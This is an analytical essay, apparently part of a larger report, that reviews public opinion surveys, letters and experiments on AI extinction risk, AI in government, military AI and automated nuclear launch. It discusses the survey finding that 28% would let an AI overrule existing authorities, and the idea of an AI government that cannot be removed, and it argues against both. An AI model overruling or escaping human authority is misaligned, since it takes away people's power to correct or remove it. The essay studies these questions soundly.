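In spring 2023, soon after technology leaders called for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems, a reporter asked people in Austin, Texas, whether AI could end humanity. Fox News' *If we've learned anything from Terminator* quotes five of them. Joshua, a bartender, took the Terminator films as a warning that robots could take over. Zachary was not concerned and thought there were already plenty of safeguards. Ryan expected AI to be a useful tool but could see people and businesses "taking advantage of it". A man who worked in cybersecurity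 hoped AI would make firefighting and bomb disposal safer.

Leigh, a lawyer, was the only one of the five to mention nuclear war. She thought nobody should put AI "in charge of nuclear war or bombs", because it cannot reason ethically and needs human oversight. She did not compare the dangers of the two. Leigh trusted human judgement more than a program's, though someone who considered people too reckless to keep nuclear weapons might have reached the opposite conclusion.

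In *Debating College Students About AI Extinction*, Shapira asked students and visitors at the University of California, Berkeley, whether they worried that AI might take over and kill everybody. He hosts a show about the danger of extinction from AI and promotes a pause, and he wanted to know why students had not joined the cause. Robin told him there were "a lot of other things we should be worrying about", much like the largest group in the Rethink Priorities follow-up. Jack, a philosophy student, saw political failure as a reason to fear AI and thought the world was heading towards disaster unless politics changed a great deal. When Shapira asked about a pause, one interviewee answered "Hell no!", while another, an economist, said he didn't think he was opposed to it.

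Newspaper readers wrote about human failings more directly in 2026. In September, the Los Angeles Times printed letters by Jacobs and Smallberg (2026), among others, in *AI isn't the only danger to humanity that companies should rein in*. Jacobs comes closest to the survival version. She had read that leading researchers put the chance of AI wiping out civilisation within a decade at 10%, and asked whether anyone had calculated a similar percentage for climate change or nuclear weapons. In the break-even formula's terms, she had p and was asking for q, the background risk. She wrote that she would hate to escape destruction by AI only to die in a nuclear war or an environmental collapse. She closed with "Maybe ask AI" after asking whether humans could cooperate to save civilisation.

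The letter contains most of the argument: other dangers that may be just as bad, doubt about whether people can deal with them, and a suggestion that AI might help. But Jacobs doesn't conclude that anyone should accept the risk of building more powerful AI. She was delighted that the heads of AI companies were talking about cooperating on a solution, and hoped that companies and countries could do the same for other threats. Her last line may well be a joke.

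Other readers cited human failings as a reason for caution. One writer on the same page was not reassured by the president's claim that AI would be fine, because he had promised a "four-to-five-week" war in Iran and it was entering its sixth month. Another pointed out that human hackers can already break into power grids and water systems, and asked why AI couldn't learn to do the same. Smallberg thought AI was unlikely to kill everyone within a decade but said that it was already killing some people. He complained that no human was held accountable, and wanted AI companies to face civil and criminal liability. His proposal could work even if people are neither wise nor good, as long as they respond to incentives.

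In *There is no rogue AI, only rogue program directors*, May (2026) recalls her time in the 1950s with a group of astronomers who used an early mainframe computer. The watchword then was "garbage in, garbage out", and she thinks it holds for AI. Several participants in the Rethink Priorities follow-up also said that AI only does what people program it to do, and they found this reassuring. May agrees that people determine what AI does, but she finds this worrying because she does not trust the executives who direct the programming.

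The same newspaper had already printed letters by Phillips and Muir under the title *AI models do reflect our values* (2026). Phillips was responding to a researcher's worry that nobody can reliably make AI share human values. She thinks AI already shares them, and that the values behind most business decisions are power and profit. If she is right, AI that was successfully made to resemble its makers would still have the failings that were supposed to justify building it.

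In *It's not all bad*, a letter to a local newspaper in Quebec, Wills questions whether fewer mistakes would be an improvement at all. He credits AI with cleaning up old Beatles recordings and helping archaeologists interpret ancient carvings, but he urges readers to reclaim "your right to make and correct your own mistakes". The error-rate version of the fallibility argument assumes that mistakes are only harmful. Wills values making his own decisions, including bad ones, so evidence that a machine errs less often would not answer his objection.

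Chaggar (2026) wrote one of the responses in *Letters*, in the December issue of the British magazine Prospect. She works for the campaign group Big Brother Watch, so she is not an ordinary member of the public. She listed harm from automated decisions that institutions already make, such as shops falsely accusing customers because of faulty facial recognition and an algorithm that favoured older patients over young people waiting for liver transplants. A doctoral student, responding to the same article in a letter on the same page, wrote that the most capable systems were advancing faster than people's ability to control them and that experts' warnings deserved attention. He wanted independent democratic institutions to regulate AI. Neither writer suggested that AI should make decisions because people make them badly.

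No one in these interviews and letters states the argument from human fallibility outright. They mention greedy executives, careless governments and broken political promises, usually as reasons to restrain AI or the people who control it. They also seem to emphasize human wrongdoing more than the public as a whole does. For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues asked 330 Americans, a sample resembling the population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics, to write down their fears and hopes about AI. The main fear was AI getting out of control.

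### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

People may also change their answers after hearing the case for taking AI risk seriously. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

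About 180 people attended the event, and the researchers could match survey answers from before and after it for 89 of them. Agreement with the CAIS statement rose from 93% to 96%, or about two people, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%, or about 11 people. Because 93% already agreed beforehand, overall agreement had little room to rise, so the change in strong agreement is more informative.

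The audience was unusual. In 2024, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same sentence. The people at the talk had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. Two years of progress in AI may also account for some of the difference. These concerns apply less to the rise during the evening, because the same people answered both times. But people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

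The researchers also asked how likely it was that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The biggest shift was among the 15 people who had previously heard little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimates and none of whom lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, though two people are too few to show a trend.

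People could agree with the CAIS statement without thinking catastrophe was likely. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed but only 57% put the risk at 40% or more, so at least 36% agreed while giving a lower figure. Most of them could have accepted the survival version of the argument if they had thought the danger without AI was large enough. The audience's estimates of the risk from AI rose after the talk, but the survey had no question about the danger without AI, so it doesn't show whether the talk changed anyone's view of that danger.

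## Whether people would rather be governed by AI than by politicians

The error-rate version of the argument from human fallibility should appeal most where people already think badly of the human decision-makers, as they do in politics. In spring 2023, a median of 74% across 24 countries said that elected officials do not care what people like them think, according to Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal*. In the United States and Spain, at least 80% said so.

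### European opinion in 2019 and 2021

IE University, in Spain, surveyed Europeans about AI in government twice before chatbots such as ChatGPT became popular. In January 2019 it asked adults how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour, according to *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019). The 2,576 respondents came from SurveyMonkey's online panel, whose members receive small payments for taking part.

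Two years later, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) asked about a different proposal, to reduce the number of national parliamentarians and give their seats to an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". This time 51% of Europeans were in favour, though only 16% strongly. Support was 75% in China and 40% in the United States. In the UK, 69% were against.

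The 2019 and 2021 questions proposed giving AI different amounts of power, so the apparent doubling in support may not reflect a change in opinion. In 2019 respondents could imagine a machine running the country by itself, whereas in 2021 the algorithm would hold only some of the seats in a parliament, where human members could outvote it. Some people would also welcome any plan to have fewer politicians, regardless of what replaced them. Respondents in 2021 were also told that the algorithm would serve their interests, which many people doubt that politicians do, so those who believed this had little reason to object.

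The answer options probably affected the results too. The 2021 question had no "don't know" option, so undecided people had to take a side. The 2019 report's country figures average 29%, so its headline figure of 25% is probably a share of all respondents, including those who gave no answer. Comparing only the six countries in both reports is fairer.

| Country | 2019: in favour of AI making important national decisions | 2021: in favour of giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm |
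|---|---|---|
| UK | 31% | 31% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% |
| France | 25% | 52% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% |
| Spain | 26% | 66% |

The average for these six countries rose from about 31% to 50%. The new wording can't fully explain the rise, because support didn't rise in the UK and the Netherlands. Chance can't explain the pattern either. NBC Washington reported that the 2021 survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, which is about 250 per country. Even with a random sample of that size, each figure could be off by six points, but Spain's rose by 40.

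Distrust of politicians may be part of the reason people supported having fewer parliamentarians, but it isn't enough to make a majority do so. That explanation would fit Spain, but not the United States, where distrust of elected officials is just as widespread and 60% opposed the idea.

The university's researchers attributed both results mainly to disillusionment with politics. In *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*, Bischof reports that Diego Rubio linked the 2019 figure to growing mistrust of governments and politicians. In Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows*, Oscar Jonsson, one of the main researchers in 2021, said that belief in democracy had been declining for decades and that few people knew their MP or what their MP was doing. Neither survey asked people for their reasons, so these explanations are educated guesses.

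Headlines made the results sound more radical than they were. IE University's press release *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* adds a comparison with politicians that the 2019 question did not make. Another of its releases, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, omits that the proposal was to replace only some MPs. The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* (2021) goes further and extends the proposal to the whole government.

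Other answers in the same surveys suggest that most people had not given up on elected government. In 2019, 70% thought that new technologies would do more harm than good over the next decade without proper control, and 72% wanted governments to limit how many jobs businesses could replace with machines. The 2019 report calls this a paradox, since people were turning for protection to the governments they were disillusioned with. In 2021, 72% said they would vote by smartphone if it were completely secure. When the university asked what would most improve people's belief in democracy, ending corruption came first and electing a strong leader came last, though AI wasn't among the options.

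### What the Global Dialogues found

More recent evidence comes from Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public opinion about AI for governments and AI companies to use. The project recruits participants through Prolific, the paid-study website that the Existential Risk Observatory also uses, and they spend 15 to 60 minutes on a platform called Remesh, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*. They answer questions there in their own words and vote on one another's answers. AI companies and other partners can submit questions.

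Each round in 2025 had about 1,000 participants from around 70 countries. Agnew, the project's research director, reported that about 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The organisation said agreement rose slightly with each of three rounds between March and August 2025, but the figure it gave in 2026 was no higher, at 36.6%.

These percentages are not estimates for the world's population. The project has described its participants as a representative sample of the globe, but it cautioned in its account of the ninth round, in 2026, that the survey is "not a nationally representative opinion poll". That round had 1,103 participants from 69 countries, or about 16 per country. The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges that they all had reliable internet access, that two-thirds were under 35, and that they were more urban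 and more used to digital technology than most people. Such a group probably likes the idea of AI in government more than the general public does. In IE University's 2021 survey, over 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 supported giving seats to an algorithm, while most people over 55 opposed it.

Even so, more than a third is a large share to agree that AI could do better than their own government. They need not think highly of AI to agree, since someone who expects politicians to get most things wrong could expect AI to get nearly as many wrong.

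### Do 58% trust chatbots more than politicians?

A larger figure from the same project has become better known: the claim that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (August 2026) repeated it. The wording comes from the Collective Intelligence Project itself, in its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* and the accompanying post, *How the World Lives with AI*.

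Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* and Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) report the result differently, as two separate shares: 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. This version is almost certainly correct. The questions, as the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes them, measured how far people trusted chatbots and other actors, such as community leaders, to act in their best interests. They did not require anyone to choose between a chatbot and a politician.

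The 58% is the share of people who trusted their chatbot, and the comparison with elected officials was added afterwards. The share who trusted only their chatbot could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusted elected officials also trusted their chatbot, to 58%, if nobody trusted both. Some people who trusted both, or distrusted both, may still have trusted one more than the other. To find out how many people trusted chatbots more, someone would have to compare each participant's two answers.

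The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* gives a third version, in which 58% agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. This probably combines the figure from the question about trust in chatbots with the wording of the question about decisions, for which the organisation's other posts give 37%. Tech and Social Cohesion gives 38% for the decisions question in the fourth round, when 58% trusted their chatbot. At least 20% of participants in that round therefore trusted their chatbot without agreeing that AI would make better decisions than the government.

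People can trust a chatbot to act in their interests without wanting it to govern. A chatbot helps one user at a time, while a politician has to decide between people who want different things and will often disappoint some of them. Project Liberty calls comparing the two "apples-to-oranges" because people use chatbots as companions, therapists and sources of praise, which they don't ask of elected officials. People can also choose their chatbot and drop it if they dislike it, but many are represented by a politician they voted against. An AI that set taxes would have to disappoint people too, and would lose much of the chatbot's advantage in trust.

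### Distrust of politicians is not the same as distrust of humans

In the Global Dialogues, people trusted AI chatbots more than politicians, corporations, civil servants and faith leaders, but less than family doctors and public research institutions. If people trusted chatbots because humans make too many mistakes, chatbots should have ranked above doctors and researchers too, since doctors misdiagnose patients and researchers publish results that turn out to be wrong. People seem to be judging who is on their side more than who makes the fewest errors.

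People tend to complain about politicians' motives as well as their mistakes. Across OECD member countries, mostly wealthy democracies, 40% of people believe that elected officials "do not care about people like me", according to the OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government*. A politician who made few mistakes but worked for donors would still deserve that complaint, as would an accurate AI that worked for its owners.

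People trust AI companies much less than the chatbots those companies make, which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes that distrust of politicians will lead people to welcome AI in government. In figures that Agnew gives, 56.6% of participants trusted AI chatbots and 15.5% distrusted them, while 34.6% trusted AI companies and 36.9% distrusted them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% trusted chatbots but not the companies. This gap may not matter to someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday, but it matters a great deal if the company can change how its chatbot distributes public money.

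If a government built and ran its own AI, people who distrust politicians would have to trust them to set its goals. OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that more than four in ten people surveyed thought AI could help governments improve services or cut costs, but fewer were confident that governments would ensure fairness, transparency, privacy and effective human oversight. The survey used representative samples in 38 countries and was carried out mostly between September and November 2025, according to OECD's *Drivers of trust over time*.

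### Which decisions people would hand over

People answering general questions about trust have to imagine what the AI would do. When survey respondents consider a specific decision, most want a human to make it, even if they learn that the AI may be more accurate.

IE University told its 2021 survey respondents that AI could make decisions "with accuracy often surpassing humans", then asked whether they would prefer a human or an AI to make particular decisions. About a third of Europeans preferred AI to decide on a work visa, 30% on welfare payments and 25% on a mortgage. No more than 20% preferred it to decide on bail or make a medical diagnosis. In the UK, the figures were 24% for visas, 22% for welfare, 20% for mortgages, and no more than 10% for bail or diagnosis. So at least about three-quarters of British respondents wanted a human to make each decision, despite having just read that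 AI is often more accurate.

Some respondents may not have believed that statement, or may have thought it didn't apply to cases like theirs. In a purer test, the 2025 edition of IE University's *European Tech Insights* found that 90% of Europeans would prefer an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI. Those who accepted that the AI would be flawless must have rejected it for some reason other than its mistakes. But people deal with a boss every day, and they might care less about having a human process their visa application.

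In the ninth round of the Global Dialogues, 65.8% of respondents said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans, and 70.6% said the same about setting a criminal sentence. One of the most widely supported reasons was that "we humans are the ones affected" and so should make the decision, which at least 45% of every demographic group agreed with. This is a claim about who has the right to decide, so better evidence about error rates would not answer it.

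When the Collective Intelligence Project asked how people would most like to handle decisions in their community, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them, although 36.6% said AI could make better decisions than their elected representatives. Most people didn't want to hand the decision over at all, and only 8.4% wanted a human to decide for them. Among those who did want to hand it over, about three in ten chose AI, which is not far from 36.6%. People may be more willing to hand over decisions in national politics, where nobody can study every bill, so the 3.7% probably understates how many would accept an AI in that role.

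The most popular choice, at 49.7%, was an AI that helps people understand the issues while they decide for themselves. People also tended to prefer AI help to human help. For decisions about spending local taxes, 47.8% wanted AI assistance and 28% wanted human assistance. But only 13.5% would base new policies or rules on common ground identified by an AI.

Americans seem even less willing. Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and 1,000 AI experts, and only 13% of the public would trust AI with important decisions, compared with 51% of the experts. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the surveys with the podcast host Wiblin in September 2025.

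Americans' low opinion of politicians makes the 13% more striking. At least 80% of Americans think elected officials don't care about people like them, and according to the interview, the public trusts neither government nor companies to regulate AI. If distrust of human decision-makers were enough to make people turn to AI, Americans should be among the keenest to do so. The experts' 51% suggests that confidence in the technology matters more. The experts know more about AI than most people, though many also have careers that depend on its success, and almost half still wouldn't trust it with important decisions.

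In the same Pew research, 60% of Americans said AI should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country. Wiblin wasn't sure whether they objected to AI helping officials at all or only to AI having the final say. Support for narrower uses suggests that many would accept some help: 70% were happy for AI to search for fraud in government benefits, and 61% for it to identify suspects in a crime. An AI that finds a suspicious benefit claim can still leave a person to decide what to do about it.

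### Keeping the power to remove a government

Someone who prefers a chatbot to a politician she dislikes is making a relative judgement. She might give her MP two out of ten for trustworthiness and her chatbot four, but still think four is too low for anyone who writes the criminal law. Her preference could also reverse after an election if she liked the new MP, even if AI hadn't changed.

None of the proposals in these surveys made clear that people would lose the power to remove the AI. An algorithm with a few seats in parliament would serve under laws that the human members could change. Albania's government went further in September 2025 by appointing a chatbot named Diella as a minister, which Project Liberty cites as a sign that trust is moving from institutions to chatbots. But a government can normally dismiss a minister it has appointed, and voters can vote out the government.

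The power to remove a government matters because the harm from its mistakes depends on how long they last as well as how many it makes. Suppose an elected government passes ten bad laws, and its successor repeals them all after four years. Counting each law separately, the country has had 40 years of bad law. An AI government that nobody can overrule might pass only two bad laws, but if each lasts for 30 years, the total is 60 years, so it does more damage despite making a fifth as many mistakes.

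Supporters of AI government could reply that elected governments leave plenty of bad laws in place, and that a capable AI might notice its mistakes and repeal them within weeks. That is possible, but the AI would have to recognise the same mistakes as the people living under its laws. If it didn't, they would have no way to force a change, whereas voters can remove an elected government even when it thinks it is doing well.

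The Next Web made a related objection in 2021, that voters can ask a politician to explain a bad decision and demand that it never happen again, but cannot do this with most AI systems. The objection is somewhat weaker now that chatbots can explain their answers fluently. However, a chatbot's explanation, like a politician's, may not give the real reason for a decision. Voters who don't believe a politician's explanation can at least vote the politician out.

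In the 2025 Global Dialogues, 28% of participants thought that an AI system should overrule existing rules or authorities when its calculations point to a better outcome, according to the Collective Intelligence Project. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to support for unchecked AI. It is a large minority, and the result fits the error-rate version of the argument. But the wording doesn't specify who decides what counts as a better outcome or whether anyone could reverse the AI's decision, so someone who agreed might have been thinking of an ambulance that ignores a red light.

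These answers are even weaker evidence of how people feel about being governed by a superintelligence. People who trust their chatbot are judging a product they have used, and they can ignore its advice or stop using it. A superintelligence in charge of a country would not need their permission to act, and they could not switch to a competitor. A person could reasonably trust a chatbot and fear a superintelligence, just as someone can trust a financial adviser without wanting to give the adviser permanent control of her bank account.

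Giving such a system permanent power would also worsen people's lack of influence, one of the things they dislike about politics now, because they could not vote it out. In the ninth round of the Global Dialogues, 48.7% of participants said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. And 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part in a decision if an AI sent them a personalised report on how the decision would affect their household. They wanted AI to give them more influence over decisions.

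## Whether people would let AI decide on nuclear launch and killing in war

The error-rate version of the argument should be most persuasive for nuclear war, the standard example of where human fallibility could lead. If one person's bad judgement could kill millions, it might be safer to take the decision out of human hands, although one of the best-known nuclear near misses began with a machine's mistake.

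On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the key officer on duty, correctly believed that the computer had made an error and decided not to report the warning to his superiors. If he had reported it, the Soviet leadership might have ordered immediate retaliation, as Schwartz and Horowitz explain in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Supporters of human control can point out that a person caught the machine's false alarm. Their opponents can reply that this depended on one man's judgement, and that a more frightened or obedient officer might have believed the computer. Both points are right, but a single case can't show whether people or machines make this kind of mistake more often.

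In another case, the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Someone who knew only about this case might want to give machines more authority than someone who knew only about Petrov would.

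In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 61% of Americans are uneasy with this. That is good evidence that people distrust the way humans control nuclear weapons now, but it doesn't show that they would prefer a machine. The simplest remedy is to require a second person's consent. If a president had a 1% chance of ordering an unjustified launch in a crisis, and a second official had a one-in-five chance of going along with it, the risk would fall to 0.2% without any AI.

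Adding people to the decision helps only if they can stop a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their study, that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Such delegation lets more people start a war, so someone who distrusts the president's judgement has little reason to welcome it.

### Support for military uses of AI

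The broadest recent evidence on attitudes to AI in war comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a survey of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries and territories. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The research company Ipsos ran the survey online between late January and early March 2026. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting any answers.

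Three of the six uses are non-lethal and three are lethal. Within each group, the AI does progressively more of the work. The table gives the average score for each use in four countries, and the simple average across all nine countries.

| What the AI does | UK | US | Germany | China | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
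| Recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Identifies potential targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

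The fully autonomous lethal system scored lowest of all the uses in every country, even Taiwan, where its average was highest at 5.06. Its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the UK. (Jungherr and colleagues mistakenly give the midpoint as 3.5, but this doesn't affect the result.) People seem fairly comfortable with AI that helps soldiers find and attack targets, and less comfortable when no human takes part. In both the UK and the United States, answers about the autonomous system varied more than answers about any other use, so many people there must have been firmly for or against it, even though the averages were near the middle.

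The same respondents were much stricter when asked about the principle. They rated, again from 1 to 7, their agreement that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The average was 6.05 in the United States, 6.13 in the UK and 5.49 in China, where it was lowest. Taken literally, the principle rules out the autonomous system, yet many people seem to have accepted both. This is probably partly because the survey described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", which might bring to mind a machine shooting down missiles rather than one hunting people. It is also easier to agree with a principle than to apply it to a weapon that might protect one's own soldiers.

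The averages in the table may make the public look more accepting than it is. They exclude the people, about 12% of the sample, who rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". Those people tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy and to see fewer benefits in AI. Opinion is also far from settled in some countries, since the rate of "cannot assess" answers ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France.

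### What makes people accept military AI

Jungherr and colleagues tested three main explanations for these attitudes. People's views on military AI might depend on their views of AI in general, on whether they think machines should ever decide to kill, or on whether they find military force acceptable.

Belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support for the six uses. With other differences held constant, each extra point on a seven-point scale of that belief went with 0.45 points more support. Willingness to accept military force came next, at 0.17 points for each extra point. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to support for the six uses as a whole. It predicted lower support for the fully autonomous system, but even there a favourable view of AI was about four times as strong a predictor.

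People who worried more about the risks of AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, the reverse of what the researchers expected. Some of them may think that if a technology is dangerous, their country shouldn't let its enemies be the only ones to have it. Others may see AI as important, and so rate both its risks and its uses highly. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

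The other surprise bears more directly on human fallibility. The researchers had expected more support among people with little confidence in the international order, meaning those who doubt that shared rules help to secure peace or that countries can manage global crises. Instead, support rose slightly with confidence, by 0.10 points for each extra point. The survey had no question about how often soldiers or commanders make mistakes, so it doesn't directly test the error-rate version of the argument. But it provides no evidence that people accept military AI because they have given up on human institutions.

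The survey also measured agreement that AI "will help humanity to address existential threats more successfully", which is close to a premise of the survival version. People agreed only mildly on average, with scores from 4.12 in France to 5.14 in China, and 4.44 in the United States. In every country except China, they agreed more strongly that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats, with an American average of 5.59. The word "unchecked" makes that warning easier to accept, because someone can agree with it and still expect governments to keep AI under control. Still, the two averages suggest that many people believe AI could both protect humanity and endanger it. The responses don't show which effect people expect to be larger, and the break-even risk depends on that comparison.

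### Automated nuclear launch

The best evidence on nuclear weapons comes from Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments in Britain, which tested how people respond when an enemy lets a computer decide whether to launch. None of the six uses in the nine-country survey involves nuclear weapons.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for launching nuclear weapons, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, which may still be active in some form. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it could still communicate with the country's leaders. If it couldn't, it was designed to treat them as dead and pass the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

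An automated system might make a nuclear threat more believable. Using nuclear weapons against another nuclear power would be suicidal, so the other side may assume that a leader who threatens to do it is bluffing. It is like a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, the other knows that he can no longer swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer could have the same effect, because "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal", as the political scientist Dan Reiter put it in a line quoted by Schwartz and Horowitz.

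In September 2023, researchers asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin would carry out the threat himself. In the other, an AI system would make the final decision instead of Putin, launching automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO attack. Each participant read only one version, and both versions stated that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order.

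People who read about the automated system thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to carry out its threat than did those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more reluctant to defy the threat, with about 20% strongly opposed to using British missiles or aircraft, compared with 11% in the Putin group. Even so, between 42% and 47% in the two groups supported using them. Automation did not significantly affect how threatening people considered Russia or whether they wanted higher military spending, perhaps because any nuclear threat was alarming enough.

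A second experiment, on about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out the statement about who would make the final decision, because real systems might let a human override the computer. Participants still found the automated threat more credible. The difference in their willingness to defy it was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, the researchers tried the softer wording on 117 members of the British parliament, showing each both versions. The MPs put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons at about 39% in either case, so automation did not make the threat more credible. Yet they were about nine points less likely to support crossing Putin's line when the launch was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system that nobody can bargain with, and so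 preferred to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from a computer.

The earlier version of the study also compared explicit nuclear threats with a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. The explicit threats were more credible and more effective, whether or not a computer would carry them out, so a leader could get part of the effect of an automated threat just by making the threat explicit. The experiments removed the doubt there would be in a real crisis, when the other side would have to work out whether the automated system existed and whether anyone had turned it on.

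### Why a credible threat is not an approved one

The British participants were judging an enemy's system, not choosing one for their own country, so finding an automated threat believable doesn't mean they wanted anyone to make one. The threat worked because it frightened people. In the first experiment, participants also thought the automated system was about 13 points more likely to cause an accidental launch, even if NATO did nothing to provoke it. This might help Putin, because the possibility of an accident gives his opponents another reason to back down, but it also gives everyone else a reason to oppose such systems. The MPs saw no such difference in the risk of accidents, perhaps because they had more faith that a government would test the system first.

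Schwartz and Horowitz state that their results do not mean countries should adopt automated launch systems. They also say it is debatable whether the public is right that a machine is more accident-prone than a person. Settling this by comparing error rates would require a record of real nuclear decisions, which barely exists.

These threats also create a problem for the error-rate version of the argument. The computer is useful to Putin because it would do what a sane person would probably refuse to do. Suppose a leader has threatened to launch if a border is crossed, the border is crossed, and he can't bring himself to give the order. Judged by whether the threat was carried out, he has failed, and a computer that launched as instructed would have made no error, even though millions of people would be dead. Human reluctance is a safeguard here, and a machine can remove it without malfunctioning.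 Anyone who argues that machines should take over because they are more reliable therefore needs to specify what they would do reliably.

### Would people catch a machine's mistake?

Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can tell when the machine is wrong. Kahn and colleagues studied two ways people can fail at this. Automation bias is relying too much on a machine, for instance by following it when it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, which they measured as rejecting a machine's advice when it is correct.

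In May 2025 the researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds the cadet then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer. Some of the advice was wrong. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

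In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those percentages also cover rounds in which the advice was correct. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, views and knowledge of AI, and skill in the practice rounds.

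Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made little difference. Across the experiment, cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, compared with 12.1% and 11.1% for the public. Testing mattered more to the cadets, who switched in 8.5% of rounds when they had read that the adviser was extensively tested and in 4.6% when they had read that it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

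Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task itself. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment should account for part of this difference, but the two groups also did the task three years apart, and public experience of AI grew enormously in between.

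Cadets appeared to reject correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, but these figures probably overstate their distrust of AI. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 such rounds. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, not only those in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who recognised the plane, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as rejecting correct advice. The result on following wrong advice is more reliable, because it counts only people who changed their answer.

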